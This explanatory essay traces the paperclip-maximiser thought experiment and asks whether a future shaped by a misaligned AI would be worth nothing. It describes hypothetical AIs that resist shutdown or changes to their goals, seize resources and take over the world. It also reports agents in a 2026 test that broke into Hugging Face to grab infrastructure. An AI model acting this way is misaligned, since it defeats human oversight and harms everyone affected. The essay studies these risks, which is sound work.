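# Paperclip maximisers and the claim that an unguided future would be worth nothing

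## What does "paperclips" stand for in arguments about AI risk?

A paperclip maximiser is a hypothetical artificial intelligence whose only final goal (a goal pursued for its own sake) is to make as many paperclips as possible. In the thought experiment, the machine is far more capable than any human being. It turns the Earth, and then a growing part of space, over to paperclip production, and nobody manages to stop it. Philosophers and AI researchers have used the example since 2003 to argue that a machine could be extremely intelligent and still have no goals that people would recognise as worthwhile.

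People who worry about AI risk now use "a future full of paperclips" to mean a future in which a misaligned AI has arranged the universe's matter to suit a goal that no one, however broad-minded, would find worthwhile. A misaligned AI is one that pursues final goals its makers would not endorse. People who use the phrase this way don't expect the future to contain literal paperclips.

### The two texts of 2003

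The fuller of the two early versions is in Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, listed ways in which a superintelligence, an intellect vastly better than the best human brains in practically every field, would differ from earlier technologies. One is that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. He wrote that a superintelligence might want only to serve humanity, but it might also have a sole goal that is "completely arbitrary", such as manufacturing paperclips, and would then resist any attempt to change that goal.

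Bostrom returns to paperclips near the end of the paper and explains how a machine could come to pursue them. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system of a superintelligence, and its top goal ends up being paperclips. It starts turning first the Earth and then "increasing portions of space into paperclip manufacturing facilities". Nobody in the paper asks for paperclips, and there is no factory or customer. Bostrom does not explain what the programmers' mistake was.

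The story also assumes that nobody stops the machine and that it keeps its goal. Bostrom thought the first superintelligence might well have no rival, so that it could thwart anyone who tried to interfere. He also expected it to keep its goal, because an agent whose top goal is X can see that turning itself into an agent that wants Y would make X less likely. He offered this as a reason to think that a friendly superintelligence would remain friendly, but the same reasoning applies to one that wants paperclips. Despite this danger, Bostrom concluded that overall risk seemed lowest if people built superintelligence with great care and as soon as possible, because it could help protect them from other dangers such as weapons based on nanotechnology.

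Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who did much to popularise the example, used the same image on 11 March 2003 in a message to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people interested in radical technological change. He wrote that he would be less disturbed if he thought the hostile AIs he was talking about would have any of the qualities under discussion apart from "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He barely developed the image into a thought experiment, and did not explain how an AI would come by such a goal. He seems to have been bothered by the emptiness of the AI that would win, as well as by the fact that it would win.

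It is unclear who had the idea first. Bostrom may have written his paper before March, and he and Yudkowsky knew each other's work. The paper cites Yudkowsky twice, though not for the paperclips.

### Any goal, and the same appetite for resources

The example illustrates two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's intelligence, whether low or high, puts almost no limit on what its final goal can be. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), which set out both theses formally, uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. That skill can serve the goal of counting the grains of sand on a beach as well as it serves any other. Bostrom also answered the objection that a really intelligent machine would notice that paperclips are pointless. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future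 pain in the ordinary way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be superb at planning, and he would use that skill to schedule painful events for Tuesdays. Bostrom treated moral facts in the same way. Even if such facts exist, and any fully rational being who grasped them would act on them, a machine could have all the planning skill and lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

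The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, and it leaves open which goals are likely. Bostrom allowed some small exceptions (a very simple mind may have no room for a very complicated goal, and a clever mind that wants to be stupid may not stay clever for long). He also noted that the thesis does not make it easy to give a machine the goal one wants. He thought an AI with a goal like paperclips would be easier to create than one with humanlike values, but that is a separate claim about engineering, which the thesis does not support. The modest core of the idea is not very controversial. When Yudkowsky challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which part he denied, Caplan (2016) agreed at once that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found the rest of the wording too full of jargon to be sure about.

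According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some of a machine's behaviour is predictable even if it could have any final goal. Certain intermediate aims help with a wide range of final goals, so Bostrom expected many intelligent agents to pursue them. One such aim is staying in existence, because most goals go better with the agent around to work on them. Another is keeping one's present goals, though he listed exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goals so that others can trust it to keep a bargain.

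For the paperclip story the aim that matters most is getting hold of resources. Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry on a reference site for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the AI material, makes the reason easy to see. It defines the machine by a utility function, a rule that scores possible outcomes. The score is the number of paperclips times the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe:

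U = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ

Here n is the number of paperclips that ever exist and tᵢ is how long the i-th one lasts. The billionth paperclip adds as much as the first if it lasts as long, so the machine never has enough. More matter and energy, better science and the means to colonise other galaxies always mean a higher score. This follows even if the machine calculates imperfectly, as long as it prefers, between two actions whose consequences it has worked out, the one it expects to lead to more paperclips. To the machine, people are a supply of atoms. In the version Yudkowsky put to Caplan, it does not hate anyone, but leaving people alive is a missed opportunity.

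There is now some evidence of this tendency in real systems. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skill. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote an investigation of the incident for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, said the agents had worked hard to get better internet infrastructure because it might be useful in general, without a very specific idea of how it would help them cheat on the test. The incident bears on how AI systems pursue their goals, but it isn't evidence about what a future built around those goals would be worth.

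### An order obeyed too well, or a goal nobody gave

Many people know the story in a form that neither man wrote in 2003. *Let's make paperclips!*, by the computer scientist Venkat Arun, tells this popular version. Someone gives a sufficiently capable AI the single objective of making as many paperclips as possible. The AI has no malice, but it might acquire resources, resist being switched off, and eventually turn everything within reach into infrastructure for making paperclips. Arun suspects that such a world would be surprisingly rich. In this version, the machine does what its owner had in mind, but to a far greater extent than the owner wanted. Specialists call this an outer alignment failure, which means that the makers specify the wrong goal and the machine faithfully adopts it.

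Yudkowsky says he intended a different lesson, which a historical note in the LessWrong wiki entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* describes as inner alignment failure. In this kind of failure, the makers give the AI a goal, possibly a sensible one, but its internal processes settle on a different goal that looks completely arbitrary to humans. Developers adjust a modern AI system over many rounds of training until it behaves as they want on the tasks they set, rather than writing its goals into it line by line. A system could behave well on those tasks while pursuing any of a number of goals.

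The documents from 2003 do not settle which reading came first. Bostrom's programmers err "in designing its goal system", which is closer to the popular version, although nobody in his paper wants paperclips. Yudkowsky gives no cause in his message, and the terms "inner alignment" and "outer alignment" came into use only years later, so the case for his reading rests on his later account of what he meant. He may well be right, but readers who took the published example to be about badly chosen goals were not misreading it.

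The difference matters a good deal for what people should do. More careful orders will help if the danger is a careless order, but not if training can leave a machine with a goal that was never in the order. The difference matters less for the worth of the resulting future, because the paperclips are worth the same however the AI acquired the goal of making them. Paperclips made to order arguably retain some human purpose, and LessWrong's entry grants that paperclips involve "a very minor human 'value'", but nobody needs a galaxy of them.

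A reader's comment on Arbital's entry takes the looser usage to its extreme. On this usage, someone who warns that a project will produce a paperclip maximiser need not expect a goal as simple or stupid as paperclips. The warning applies to any goal that differs somewhat from human preferences, on the assumption that a powerful AI pursuing it would leave a world just as worthless. This large assumption, that even a near miss would lose almost everything of value, is called the fragility of value.

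### Worthless from how wide a view?

Arbital defines "paperclip" separately from "paperclip maximiser", as a configuration of matter that we would see as "worthless even from a very cosmopolitan perspective". Someone with a cosmopolitan perspective welcomes strange minds and ways of life and does not favour what is familiar or human. If a distant ocean held a civilisation whose music no human could hear and whose friendships made no sense to us, its members' lives would count in full from this perspective. So would the lives of digital minds, if those minds had anything in them worth caring about.

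The standard is meant to answer the complaint that people call an AI's goals worthless only because they do not share them. Under Arbital's definition, a future full of strange and worthwhile lives is not a paperclip future, however little of it humans could understand, and even if the AI that made it had killed everyone on Earth first. But the definition makes "paperclips are worthless" true by stipulation, so it cannot help to show that a misaligned AI would make paperclips in this sense. That claim needs separate support, and the need is easy to overlook when "paperclips" refers both to what the AI makes and to the judgment that it is worthless.

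Other wordings are weaker. LessWrong's entry, for example, describes an AI that values something "humans would consider almost worthless". Someone could agree that this describes an AI's goal and still suspect that the humans were being narrow-minded. The argument that a misaligned future would be worth nothing depends on the wider standard.

The wiki entry went through the same shift in meaning. For a long time it described a "Paperclip Maximizer" whose goal was as many paperclips as possible. Editors later changed the name to "Squiggle Maximizer" and the goal to "paperclip-shaped-molecular-squiggles", using the word Yudkowsky had come to prefer because so many readers took the paperclips literally. LessWrong's revision history shows that the credit for the idea also changed, from Bostrom's paper to conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and then to Yudkowsky's mailing-list post. At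 least one LessWrong user objected to the changes, arguing that the paperclip maximiser as people knew it was an idea in its own right with its own lessons.

A smaller but more telling edit changed the entry's conclusion about what any future AI must value. The old entry said what the AI must value if it is not to "destroy us", while the new one says it must have something close to human values if it is not to destroy "most potential from a human perspective". This shifts the concern from survival to how much of what could have been good will ever exist, so the new wording could apply to a future in which some people survive.

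In July 2024 the AI researcher Richard Ngo published *A simple case for extreme inner misalignment*. He argued that AIs will represent things in more compressed form as they become more intelligent, that the same pressure will act on their goals, and that the simplest goals resemble squiggle-making. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the important point was that the products would have no value even from a very cosmopolitan perspective, and that it was unimportant whether they were small or simple. He said an AI might prefer to build something bigger and more complicated, like giant mechanical clocks, and that "squiggles of nickel the size of a solar system" would have no more value than tiny ones.

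He then qualified this slightly, because he thought smallness was a likely feature even if nothing else depended on it. If an AI scores one point for each object of a certain kind, and each object takes c units from a stock of resources R, the AI can make R/c objects. It therefore does best by choosing whichever object needs the fewest resources and still counts. People reason in a similar way when they buy cookies that cost a dollar rather than a hundred thousand dollars. For this reason, large numbers of small things maximise many different utility functions.

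Ngo said he found squiggles an unusually clean case to argue about because they are so clearly not valuable, and he asked for rough odds that a misaligned superintelligence would primarily value them. Yudkowsky guessed 1:3, meaning that about one in four uncontrolled superintelligences would spend most of their resources on tiny squiggles. He said he had never considered the question before that day, and claimed only that the figure did not sound wrong by more than one or two orders of magnitude in either direction. Changing the odds by two orders of magnitude either way gives a range from about 0.3% to about 97%. The guess suggests that he does not regard squiggles as the standard outcome, but it is too uncertain to support further conclusions.

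Ngo also asked whether the goals might be as complicated as a typical person's preferences about how civilisation should go. Yudkowsky said it would not shock him if they were far more complicated. He suggested that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network during training, might produce internal preferences much faster than natural selection did in humans, and that some of them might survive when the AI reflected on them. He thought the second step much less likely than the first. Alternatively, detailed noise might get into an AI's early attempts at reflection and become fixed.

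The squiggle example is persuasive because anyone can see that squiggles are worthless. But Yudkowsky himself guesses that most uncontrolled superintelligences would spend most of their resources on something else, perhaps something very intricate. He holds that this too would have no value from any angle. That is much less obvious for an intricate thing no one has described, and the squiggle example can't show that he is right.

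"Paperclips" can mean that the AI is dangerous, that its goal is arbitrary, or that the future it makes is worthless. People who use the word usually mean all three, but an AI could fit some of these descriptions without fitting the others. In an example from LessWrong's entry, an AI bent on eliminating cancer could succeed by vaporising every human being, yet its goal is not arbitrary. An AI with a goal that nobody chose could kill everyone and then fill the galaxies with minds that live well. This report is about the claim that the result would be worthless. Orthogonality and instrumental convergence give reasons to fear such a machine, but neither thesis is about the value of the universe it would leave behind.

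## Neutral compared with what?

Calling a universe of paperclips worthless gives it the value zero, and zero has to be defined by a reference point. Zero Celsius is the freezing point of water, but a scale with its zero somewhere else would rank warm and cold days in the same order. Likewise, adding 500 to the score of every possible future changes neither their ranking nor the choice between any two gambles on them, because the expected score of each gamble also goes up by 500. So the meaning of "paperclips are worth zero" is unclear until we know what else is worth zero.

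An outcome is usually called neutral if it is neither better nor worse than an empty universe, where nothing good or bad ever happens. In principle, a universe full of joy and misery could also be neutral, if the two cancelled exactly. People who call paperclips neutral mean that a universe full of them would contain nothing good or bad.

"Empty" can mean a universe with no matter at all, or one with stars and dead planets but no minds, and some theories of value treat these differently. The universe also has to stay empty for the comparison to work. In *Is a paperclipper better than nothing?*, a LessWrong thread, readers choose between two disasters. In one, everything alive dies except a paperclip-making AI, and in the other the AI dies too. Some readers chose the second because intelligent life might evolve again, and the AI would probably prevent that. They were comparing paperclips with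 a universe that might not stay empty. One participant pointed out that a cleaner question would compare the AI with a sterile universe.

### One scale, three baselines

Suppose, for illustration, that an empty universe scores 0, the present world carrying on as it is scores 1, and the best attainable future scores 1,000,000. If a paperclip universe also scores 0, it is neutral compared with an empty universe, a loss of 1 compared with the present world, and a loss of 1,000,000 compared with the best attainable future.

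| Baseline | Score | Verdict on a paperclip universe |
|---|---|---|
| An empty universe | 0 | Neutral: no gain and no loss |
| The world as it is now | 1 | A great loss: everything of value that exists today |
| The best attainable future | 1,000,000 | A loss a million times larger |

One person can hold all three verdicts at once, even when some are favourable and others are not. Suppose the paperclip universe contains a little value after all, worth 10 on this scale. It is then better than an empty universe and ten times as good as the present world, but it falls short of the best future by 999,990, or 99.999% of the available value. Two people could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether such a future is good.

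It would be strange to call that universe an improvement on the present one, since everyone now alive would be dead. The score covers only what is left after the machine has finished. If someone poisoned a village in its sleep and a forest grew over the houses, nobody would judge the poisoning by the forest. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated that sudden extinction would cut about 40 years from each of the six billion lives then in progress, or 240 billion years of life in total. Scoring whole histories instead of end states could include these losses. But on most ordinary views, killing people also wrongs them, and a better use of their atoms afterwards would not make up for it. In the LessWrong thread, everyone dies under both options, so only the end states need to be compared.

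The scale also assumes that the present world contains more good than bad. Someone who thinks that suffering outweighs happiness today would put the present world below zero and would have to score replacing it with paperclips as a gain, even if they thought the killing was wrong.

### Does anything count if no mind is there?

The argument for giving paperclips a value of exactly zero goes back at least to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. In *The Methods of Ethics*, he went through the things that people commonly judge to be good and found none that seemed good apart from some relation to consciousness. He thought this was true even of beauty, because nobody would consider it rational to produce beauty in nature that no one could ever contemplate. When people call beauty objective, he said, they usually mean that one standard holds for all minds, not that beauty exists without any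 minds.

Sidgwick took the same view of living bodies. Considered purely as movements of particles, the processes that keep a person alive seemed to him neither good nor bad. He saw nothing desirable in human organisms existing for ever without consciousness. If that is true of a working human body, it is hard to see how a paperclip could do better. Turning a dead planet into paperclips swaps one worthless arrangement for another, so the result is zero whether the baseline is an untouched lifeless universe or no matter at all. (This supposes that the AI has no experiences that count; on some views the AI itself could have a good life.)

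Sidgwick based this on what people judge on calm reflection and on common sense, by which people praise art and knowledge roughly in proportion to the happiness they produce. He admitted that the appeal to common sense was not conclusive, because several cultivated people did value such things for their own sake. The appeal is even weaker for paperclips, because people formed their common-sense judgments in a world with people in it and have had no practice judging universes without them. The argument therefore depends mostly on reflection, and reflective people have disagreed.

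G. E. Moore, in *Principia Ethica* (1903), replied that he did consider it rational to produce beauty that nobody would see. He asked readers to imagine the most beautiful world they could, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in exquisite proportion, and then the ugliest, "simply one heap of filth". They were to suppose that no human being had ever seen either world or ever would. Moore could not help thinking it better that the beautiful one should exist, and he thought there would be a duty to bring it about if nothing better were attainable.

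The example is less decisive than it looks, because anyone who tries it pictures the two worlds and so brings in an observer. Moore himself later gave up the conclusion. *The Last Man* (Roger Lamb, 2018) reports that by 1912 it seemed to Moore that nothing could be intrinsically good unless it contained some feeling, and that in 1942 he wrote that no state of affairs could be good unless somebody was having some experience. *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2005) explains that Moore also had an answer to Sidgwick that did not depend on unseen beauty. Consciousness may be necessary for anything to have value, but love or the awareness of beauty may add value once consciousness is present. So someone can agree with Sidgwick that paperclips are worth nothing without consciousness, and still reject his view that only happiness matters.

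If Moore was right in 1903, the value of a paperclip universe depends on what the paperclips replaced. Saturn's rings and the Orion nebula are presumably more beautiful than paperclips, so converting a lifeless universe into paperclips makes it worse. Compared with no matter at all, the paperclips have negative value only if they are ugly and ugliness is bad in itself. Moore's comparison doesn't establish that ugliness is bad in itself, because he claimed only that the beautiful world was better than the ugly one. It also isn't obvious that paperclips are ugly, and one participant in the LessWrong thread asked whether majestic paperclip engineering couldn't be cool.

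It is also unclear how much unseen beauty could matter. Moore called its value negligible compared with that of the consciousness of beauty, but there is a great deal of unseen beauty. Bostrom estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If the scenery around each were worth a ten-trillionth of the present world, losing all of it would be as bad as losing the present world. The same loss would count against a flourishing civilisation that dismantled the stars for its own purposes, although its people's lives might outweigh it. Few people seem to give the scenery even that much weight. A participant in *Is a paperclipper better than nothing?* considered two dead planets, one with copies of every museum and library on Earth buried where nobody would ever find them. The participant would choose the planet with the museums, but would not pay five dollars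 to do so.

In Richard Routley's "last man" example, from a 1973 paper, the last person to survive the collapse of the world sets about destroying every animal and plant he can. We can suppose he does it painlessly. Lamb explains that Routley meant the example to challenge a principle he found at the core of Western ethics, that people may do as they wish provided they don't harm others or irreparably harm themselves. The last man keeps to this principle, at least if "others" means other people, yet Routley thought his conduct plainly wrong. As Lamb points out, the example does not commit anyone to the view that living things have value of their own. Someone could judge the man's conduct wrong without assigning a value to the dead planet.

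The last man example doesn't refute Sidgwick, because he noted that most utilitarians count the pleasure of animals, and killing them painlessly would still deprive them of future pleasures. To test his view, the last man would have to destroy only things that feel nothing, such as forests. Anyone who still objects has a reason to mourn the forests that a paperclip maximiser would clear, as well as the people and animals. But destroying something good only reduces its value to zero. The loss is therefore larger than Sidgwick would allow when measured from the present world, but the paperclip maximiser's future compares with an empty universe just as it did before.

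Routley's case does not cover lifeless planets, because his last man destroys only living things. Lamb quotes H. J. McCloskey, who had already considered a lifeless object in 1965. McCloskey mentioned a duty to preserve a great painting, which even the last person in the universe might have, though he did not think it was owed to the painting. If there is a similar duty to preserve Jupiter, an AI that dismantled it would be acting wrongly, or its makers would, even if the resulting universe were no worse.

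In *On the Intrinsic Value of Information Objects and the Infosphere*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi argues that everything that exists has some worth. He treats each thing as an "information object", a bundle of properties and rules for how it behaves. A chess pawn, for example, is its colour, its position and the moves it can make, so a cork could replace the wooden piece. To argue for his view, Floridi imagines a woman, Mary, who is born brain-dead and will never reason or act freely. He thinks she still deserves respect and that Kant cannot explain why, because Kant tied moral worth to rational agency. He thinks her corpse would deserve some respect too, so he does not limit worth to living things, and he sees no good reason to exclude anything that exists.

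The argument relies heavily on the example of a corpse, and there is a simpler explanation for why we respect corpses. Floridi recalls that in the *Iliad* not even Achilles may desecrate Hector's body. But Hector had been a man, and his father wanted his body back. Respect for the dead may be respect for people, in which case it doesn't support the claim that gravel has worth.

If Floridi is right, a universe of paperclips has a value above zero, because each paperclip exists. He reserves zero for logical contradictions, which cannot exist, and no object can have a value below that. Actions can have negative value when they destroy, pollute or deplete information objects. He compares two Earths that are identical except that one has lost a unique database. He considers the Earth that still has the database very slightly better because it is richer, though he does not think destroying an old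 copy is a crime. By that standard, replacing billions of different planets with copies of one object seems terrible, and the result seems poorer than the untouched stars. But he does not say how to measure richness, so someone could reply that a paperclip has more structure than the hydrogen it came from, and that the paperclip maximiser would therefore be improving the universe.

### Worth nothing, or not comparable

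Another participant in the LessWrong thread thought that a timeline with no minds to care about anything was not worth caring about. This could mean that such a timeline is worth exactly zero, which makes it as good as an empty universe. It could also mean that the timeline has no value that anyone can compare with anything else, so it is neither better than, worse than, nor equal to an empty universe.

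A small improvement shows which of these someone believes. If the paperclip universe was exactly as good as an empty one, then adding one contented dog for an hour makes it better than the empty one. Someone who can't say that it is better did not think the two were equal. For plain paperclips, zero seems the more natural reading, since there is so little to weigh. It is less natural for the very intricate things that Yudkowsky thinks a misaligned AI might build, which may have features that people don't know how to weigh.

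The difference matters because expected-value reasoning multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results, so it needs a number for each outcome. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of producing the best future and a 90% chance of producing paperclips. With paperclips at zero, the expected value is

0.1 × 1,000,000 + 0.9 × 0 = 100,000

which is enormous next to the present world's 1. (It also takes no account of the 90% chance that everyone is killed, or of the option to wait for better odds.) If paperclips have no comparable value, the second term is missing and nobody can complete the sum. Writing zero there would treat a missing number as a known one.

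A partial remedy is to try every value that a reasonable person might assign. If those values run from −50 to 50, the total lies between 99,955 and 100,045, and the disagreement hardly matters. If they run from −200,000 to 200,000, the total lies between −80,000 and 280,000, and we can't even tell whether the gamble is better than an empty universe. An outcome that is hard to compare therefore makes little difference to such a sum only if its plausible values are small compared with those of the other outcomes.

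### Why a neutral outcome can be a catastrophe

An empty universe harms nobody, so it may seem odd to call an outcome no worse than that a catastrophe. The main reason for doing so is the argument of Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*. He begins with the suns that are now heating "empty rooms" and treats their energy as something an advanced civilisation could have used to support worthwhile lives. He takes the supercluster's 10¹³ stars and assumes that a computer built around each could perform 10⁴² operations a second. A human brain needs perhaps 10¹⁷. Dividing the total by the needs of one brain gives

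10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

simulated people at any one time, and he concludes that each century of delay in colonising the supercluster loses the potential for about that many lives. For readers who doubt that computers could support minds, he assumes ten billion biological humans around each star, which gives 10²³ people. That is about ten trillion times the present population. If value grows in proportion to the number of good lives, a score of 1,000,000 for the best future is far too low.

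Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than colonising space quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of what could be lost by never colonising at all. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, and he reckoned that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than that. He counted as existential any risk that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A paperclip maximiser fits the second description even if it counts as intelligent life itself, because it colonises the stars without anyone living a worthwhile life there.

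According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *astronomical waste*, writers who use the phrase now typically mean the value lost through failed or flawed expansion, rather than through delay, which was Bostrom's starting point. In that sense, a paperclip universe and a sterile one waste the same amount, because both score 0 where 1,000,000 was possible.

Bostrom's argument assumes that the future lives would be worth living, that a good life counts for no less when many others exist, and that it counts for no less when it comes later. He thinks the last two assumptions can be relaxed somewhat. If diversity is part of what is good, for instance, extra people may add less and less of it, but the conclusion still holds as long as some other significant part of the good keeps growing with the number of people. The argument works equally well if friendship, character or the appreciation of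 beauty is what makes a life go well, so it doesn't require a utilitarian's idea of a good life.

It does require that the absence of possible people is a loss. Many people deny this, because people who never exist cannot miss anything. Bostrom considered one such view, that extinction is bad only for people who have lived or are living. The loss is then about 40 years of life for each person alive, which he placed in the same broad range as world poverty, hunger and disease. But he thought there was at least a 1% chance that some people now alive would live to share in the colonised universe, perhaps for billions of years of experience. He conceded that wealth adds little to well-being today once people have met their basic needs, but answered that future technology might turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers. If it could, those now alive would stand to lose far more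 than 40 years each.

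## Why would most arrangements of matter be neither good nor bad?

If Sidgwick was right that nothing is good or bad apart from consciousness, matter without minds scores zero. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a further intuition, which he attributes to Yudkowsky, that a random arrangement of the universe's matter and energy would be boring. On this view, worthlessness is the normal condition of matter, and anything good or bad is an exception. The reasoning behind it is roughly this:

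1. An arrangement of matter is good or bad only if it contains minds, or processes organised in a comparable way.
2. Only a tiny share of the possible arrangements contain anything organised like that.
3. So an arrangement picked at random, with every arrangement equally likely, almost certainly contains nothing good and nothing bad.

The argument applies equally to good and bad arrangements, because suffering in a torture chamber requires working nervous systems just as enjoyment in a concert hall does. It covers only random arrangements, however. A paperclip maximiser doesn't arrange matter at random, and whether the arrangement it chose would be similar in value to a random one is a separate question.

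### Counting arrangements

Physicists count arrangements of matter to explain heat. A microstate gives the position and motion of every particle in a system. A macrostate is what someone could measure from outside, such as temperature and pressure, and a huge number of microstates can share one macrostate. If a box holds 100 gas molecules and we record only whether each is in the left or the right half, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Only one has every molecule on the left, while about 96% have between 40 and 60 there.

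The molecules keep moving, so the box passes from one arrangement to another. If they all start on the left, they soon spread out, because nearly all arrangements are spread out. *Topics on Foundations of Physics* (2026) describes this as a drift towards larger and larger groups of microstates, which ends at thermal equilibrium. The molecules still collide at equilibrium, but the temperature is the same throughout, and there are no differences left for an engine or a living thing to run on. A microstate of the box picked at random would almost certainly be an equilibrium one.

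A toy world makes the rarity of good and bad easier to calculate. Suppose a world consists of 1,000 bits, each 0 or 1, and is good only if it holds one particular 100-bit pattern at a fixed place. The other 900 bits can be anything, so the share of good worlds is

2⁹⁰⁰ ÷ 2¹⁰⁰⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ ≈ 7.9 × 10⁻³¹

or about 8 in 10³¹. If a different 100-bit pattern in the same place makes a world terrible, terrible worlds are equally rare. All the rest are neutral.

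The result also holds under looser conditions. If the good pattern can start at any of the 901 possible places, the share rises to at most 7 in 10²⁸. If the pattern must stay in place but up to ten of its bits can be wrong, the share is about 1.5 in 10¹⁷. The size of the world matters more. A random world of 10³¹ bits would contain the exact pattern about eight times on average, and the terrible pattern about as often. So the argument works only if minds are rare compared with the room available for them.

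### The chance of a brain

Ludwig Boltzmann, who pioneered this way of thinking about heat, suggested that the observable universe might be a chance fluctuation out of equilibrium. *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) recounts the astronomer Arthur Eddington's reply that a much smaller fluctuation could produce one observer with one coherent thought. Small fluctuations are exponentially more likely than large ones. Physicists now use "Boltzmann brain" for a brain that forms by chance, with false memories, and usually lasts only a moment.

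Davenport and Olum (2010), in *Are there Boltzmann brains in the vacuum?*, estimated how often this would happen in the distant future, when the expansion of the universe has thinned out all matter and left space almost empty. Space in that condition still has a very slight temperature, and objects can appear in it by chance. The probability for an object of mass M is proportional to

exp(−2πMc² / ħH)

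where c is the speed of light, ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and H is the rate at which space expands. For a one-kilogram brain they get about exp(−10⁶⁹) per unit of space and time, which is a decimal point followed by some 4 × 10⁶⁸ zeros. The observable universe has room for fewer than 10⁸⁴ brain-sized objects at once, which makes no noticeable difference to a number like that.

The exponent depends heavily on the physics. Davenport and Olum also report a figure of exp(−10⁵⁰) for a brain that exists for a tenth of a second as a vacuum fluctuation. *Probability distributions for quantum stress tensors in four dimensions* (2012) puts a similar event at exp(−10²⁶). *Why Boltzmann Brains Don't Fluctuate Into Existence From the De Sitter Vacuum* (2015) argues that empty space of this kind has no process that could produce such brains.

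The argument is about how many of the ways to arrange existing matter would make a mind. Even if one of these figures is right, it doesn't quite measure that. Davenport and Olum's formula includes an object's mass but not its organisation, so a kilogram of paperclips would get the same exp(−10⁶⁹). Nearly all of the improbability comes from getting a kilogram of anything out of empty space.

*Boltzmann brains and the scale-factor cutoff measure of the multiverse* (2008) offers a better way to count. It models a storage device that has N microstates and can hold B bits. There are 2ᴮ possible contents, each with N/2ᴮ microstates, so the share of microstates with one particular content is 2⁻ᴮ. This is the toy calculation with B in place of 100. A human brain has about 10¹⁴ connections, each of which could in principle lead to any of about 10¹¹ neurons, and the paper estimates that this wiring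 holds roughly 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ bits. At the upper figure, the share is 1 in 2 to the power of 10¹⁶, a decimal with about 3 × 10¹⁵ zeros after the point before the first nonzero digit.

That is the share for one particular brain, and many other brains would also count. But even if nine tenths of the bits could vary freely without ending the experience, the exponent would only fall from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁵. A very simple mind that took only 10,000 bits to specify would have a share of about 1 in 10³⁰¹⁰, which is far too small to expect one by chance in a universe with 10⁸⁴ places to look. The estimate also leaves out the information needed to build the device from loose atoms, which would make real brains rarer still. If every arrangement counts equally, the premise that minds are rare looks very secure.

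A universe that lasts forever could still contain Boltzmann brains, because anything with a chance above zero eventually happens. Davenport and Olum note that the number of these brains would then grow without limit. Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, argues that nobody could justifiably believe a theory on which most observers are Boltzmann brains, since anyone who believed it would have to distrust the memories and observations that supported it. If such brains form, they will form both in the emptiness that follows the paperclips and in a universe that was always empty, so they make little difference to the comparison between the two.

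### Most worlds and the average world

Counting shows what a typical world is worth, which can be very different from what worlds are worth on average. Nearly every lottery ticket wins nothing, but the average value of a ticket depends entirely on the prizes. Suppose that a good 1,000-bit world scores 10³¹ and a terrible one scores −3 × 10³¹. The average score is then

7.9 × 10⁻³¹ × (10³¹ − 3 × 10³¹) ≈ −16

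even though all but about 16 worlds in every 10³¹ score exactly zero. Someone who inspected a billion random worlds would almost certainly see only zeros and conclude, wrongly, that the average was zero too.

Even if most arrangements of matter are neutral, their average value may not be. This matters because expected-value reasoning uses the average. Carlsmith also refers to the average when he describes someone who is bored "in expectation" by a random point in the space of possibilities.

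The average value would match the typical value if good and terrible worlds cancelled out. In the toy case they are equally common, but only because both patterns have 100 bits. If the terrible pattern needed only 90, terrible worlds would be 1,024 times as common as good ones. With scores of 10³¹ for good worlds and −10³¹ for terrible ones, the average would then be about −8,000. If the good pattern were the shorter one, the average would be positive. Counting arrangements gives no reason to expect the two patterns to be the same length.

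A limit on how much a world can be worth is easier to defend. If no 1,000-bit world scores above 1,000,000 or below −1,000,000, the average is within 8 × 10⁻²⁵ of zero. Real matter seems to have a similar limit, because a fixed amount of it can support only so many lives. Bostrom estimated that the supercluster could support 10³⁸ simulated people at any one time, which is far smaller than 2 to the power of 10¹⁶.

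Large populations don't raise the average much either. Suppose all arrangements are equally likely and value grows roughly in proportion to the number of minds. If one mind forms by chance with a minute probability p, two separate minds form with a probability of about p², so doubling the value squares the probability. A random world with any minds in it would probably contain only one, briefly, and the average value is zero for all practical purposes.

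### Random by what measure?

A "random" arrangement of matter has no definite meaning until we assign a probability to each arrangement. We could make them all equally likely, or we could favour those with short descriptions. The Kolmogorov complexity K of a string of bits is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it, and a simplicity measure gives the string a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ. *Random utility function*, an entry on Arbital, applies this kind of weighting to the possible goals of an AI, and it can be applied to worlds in the same way.

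Under equal counting, a world of 1,000 zeros has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the same as any other. Weighting worlds by the length of the shortest program that prints them favours this one, because its program might need only 30 bits, which would give it a weight of 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion. Most strings have no description much shorter than themselves, so they get almost no weight. A random draw would then tend to produce a blank or repetitive world instead of noise. Such worlds, like noise, contain no minds, so the typical world is probably still neutral.

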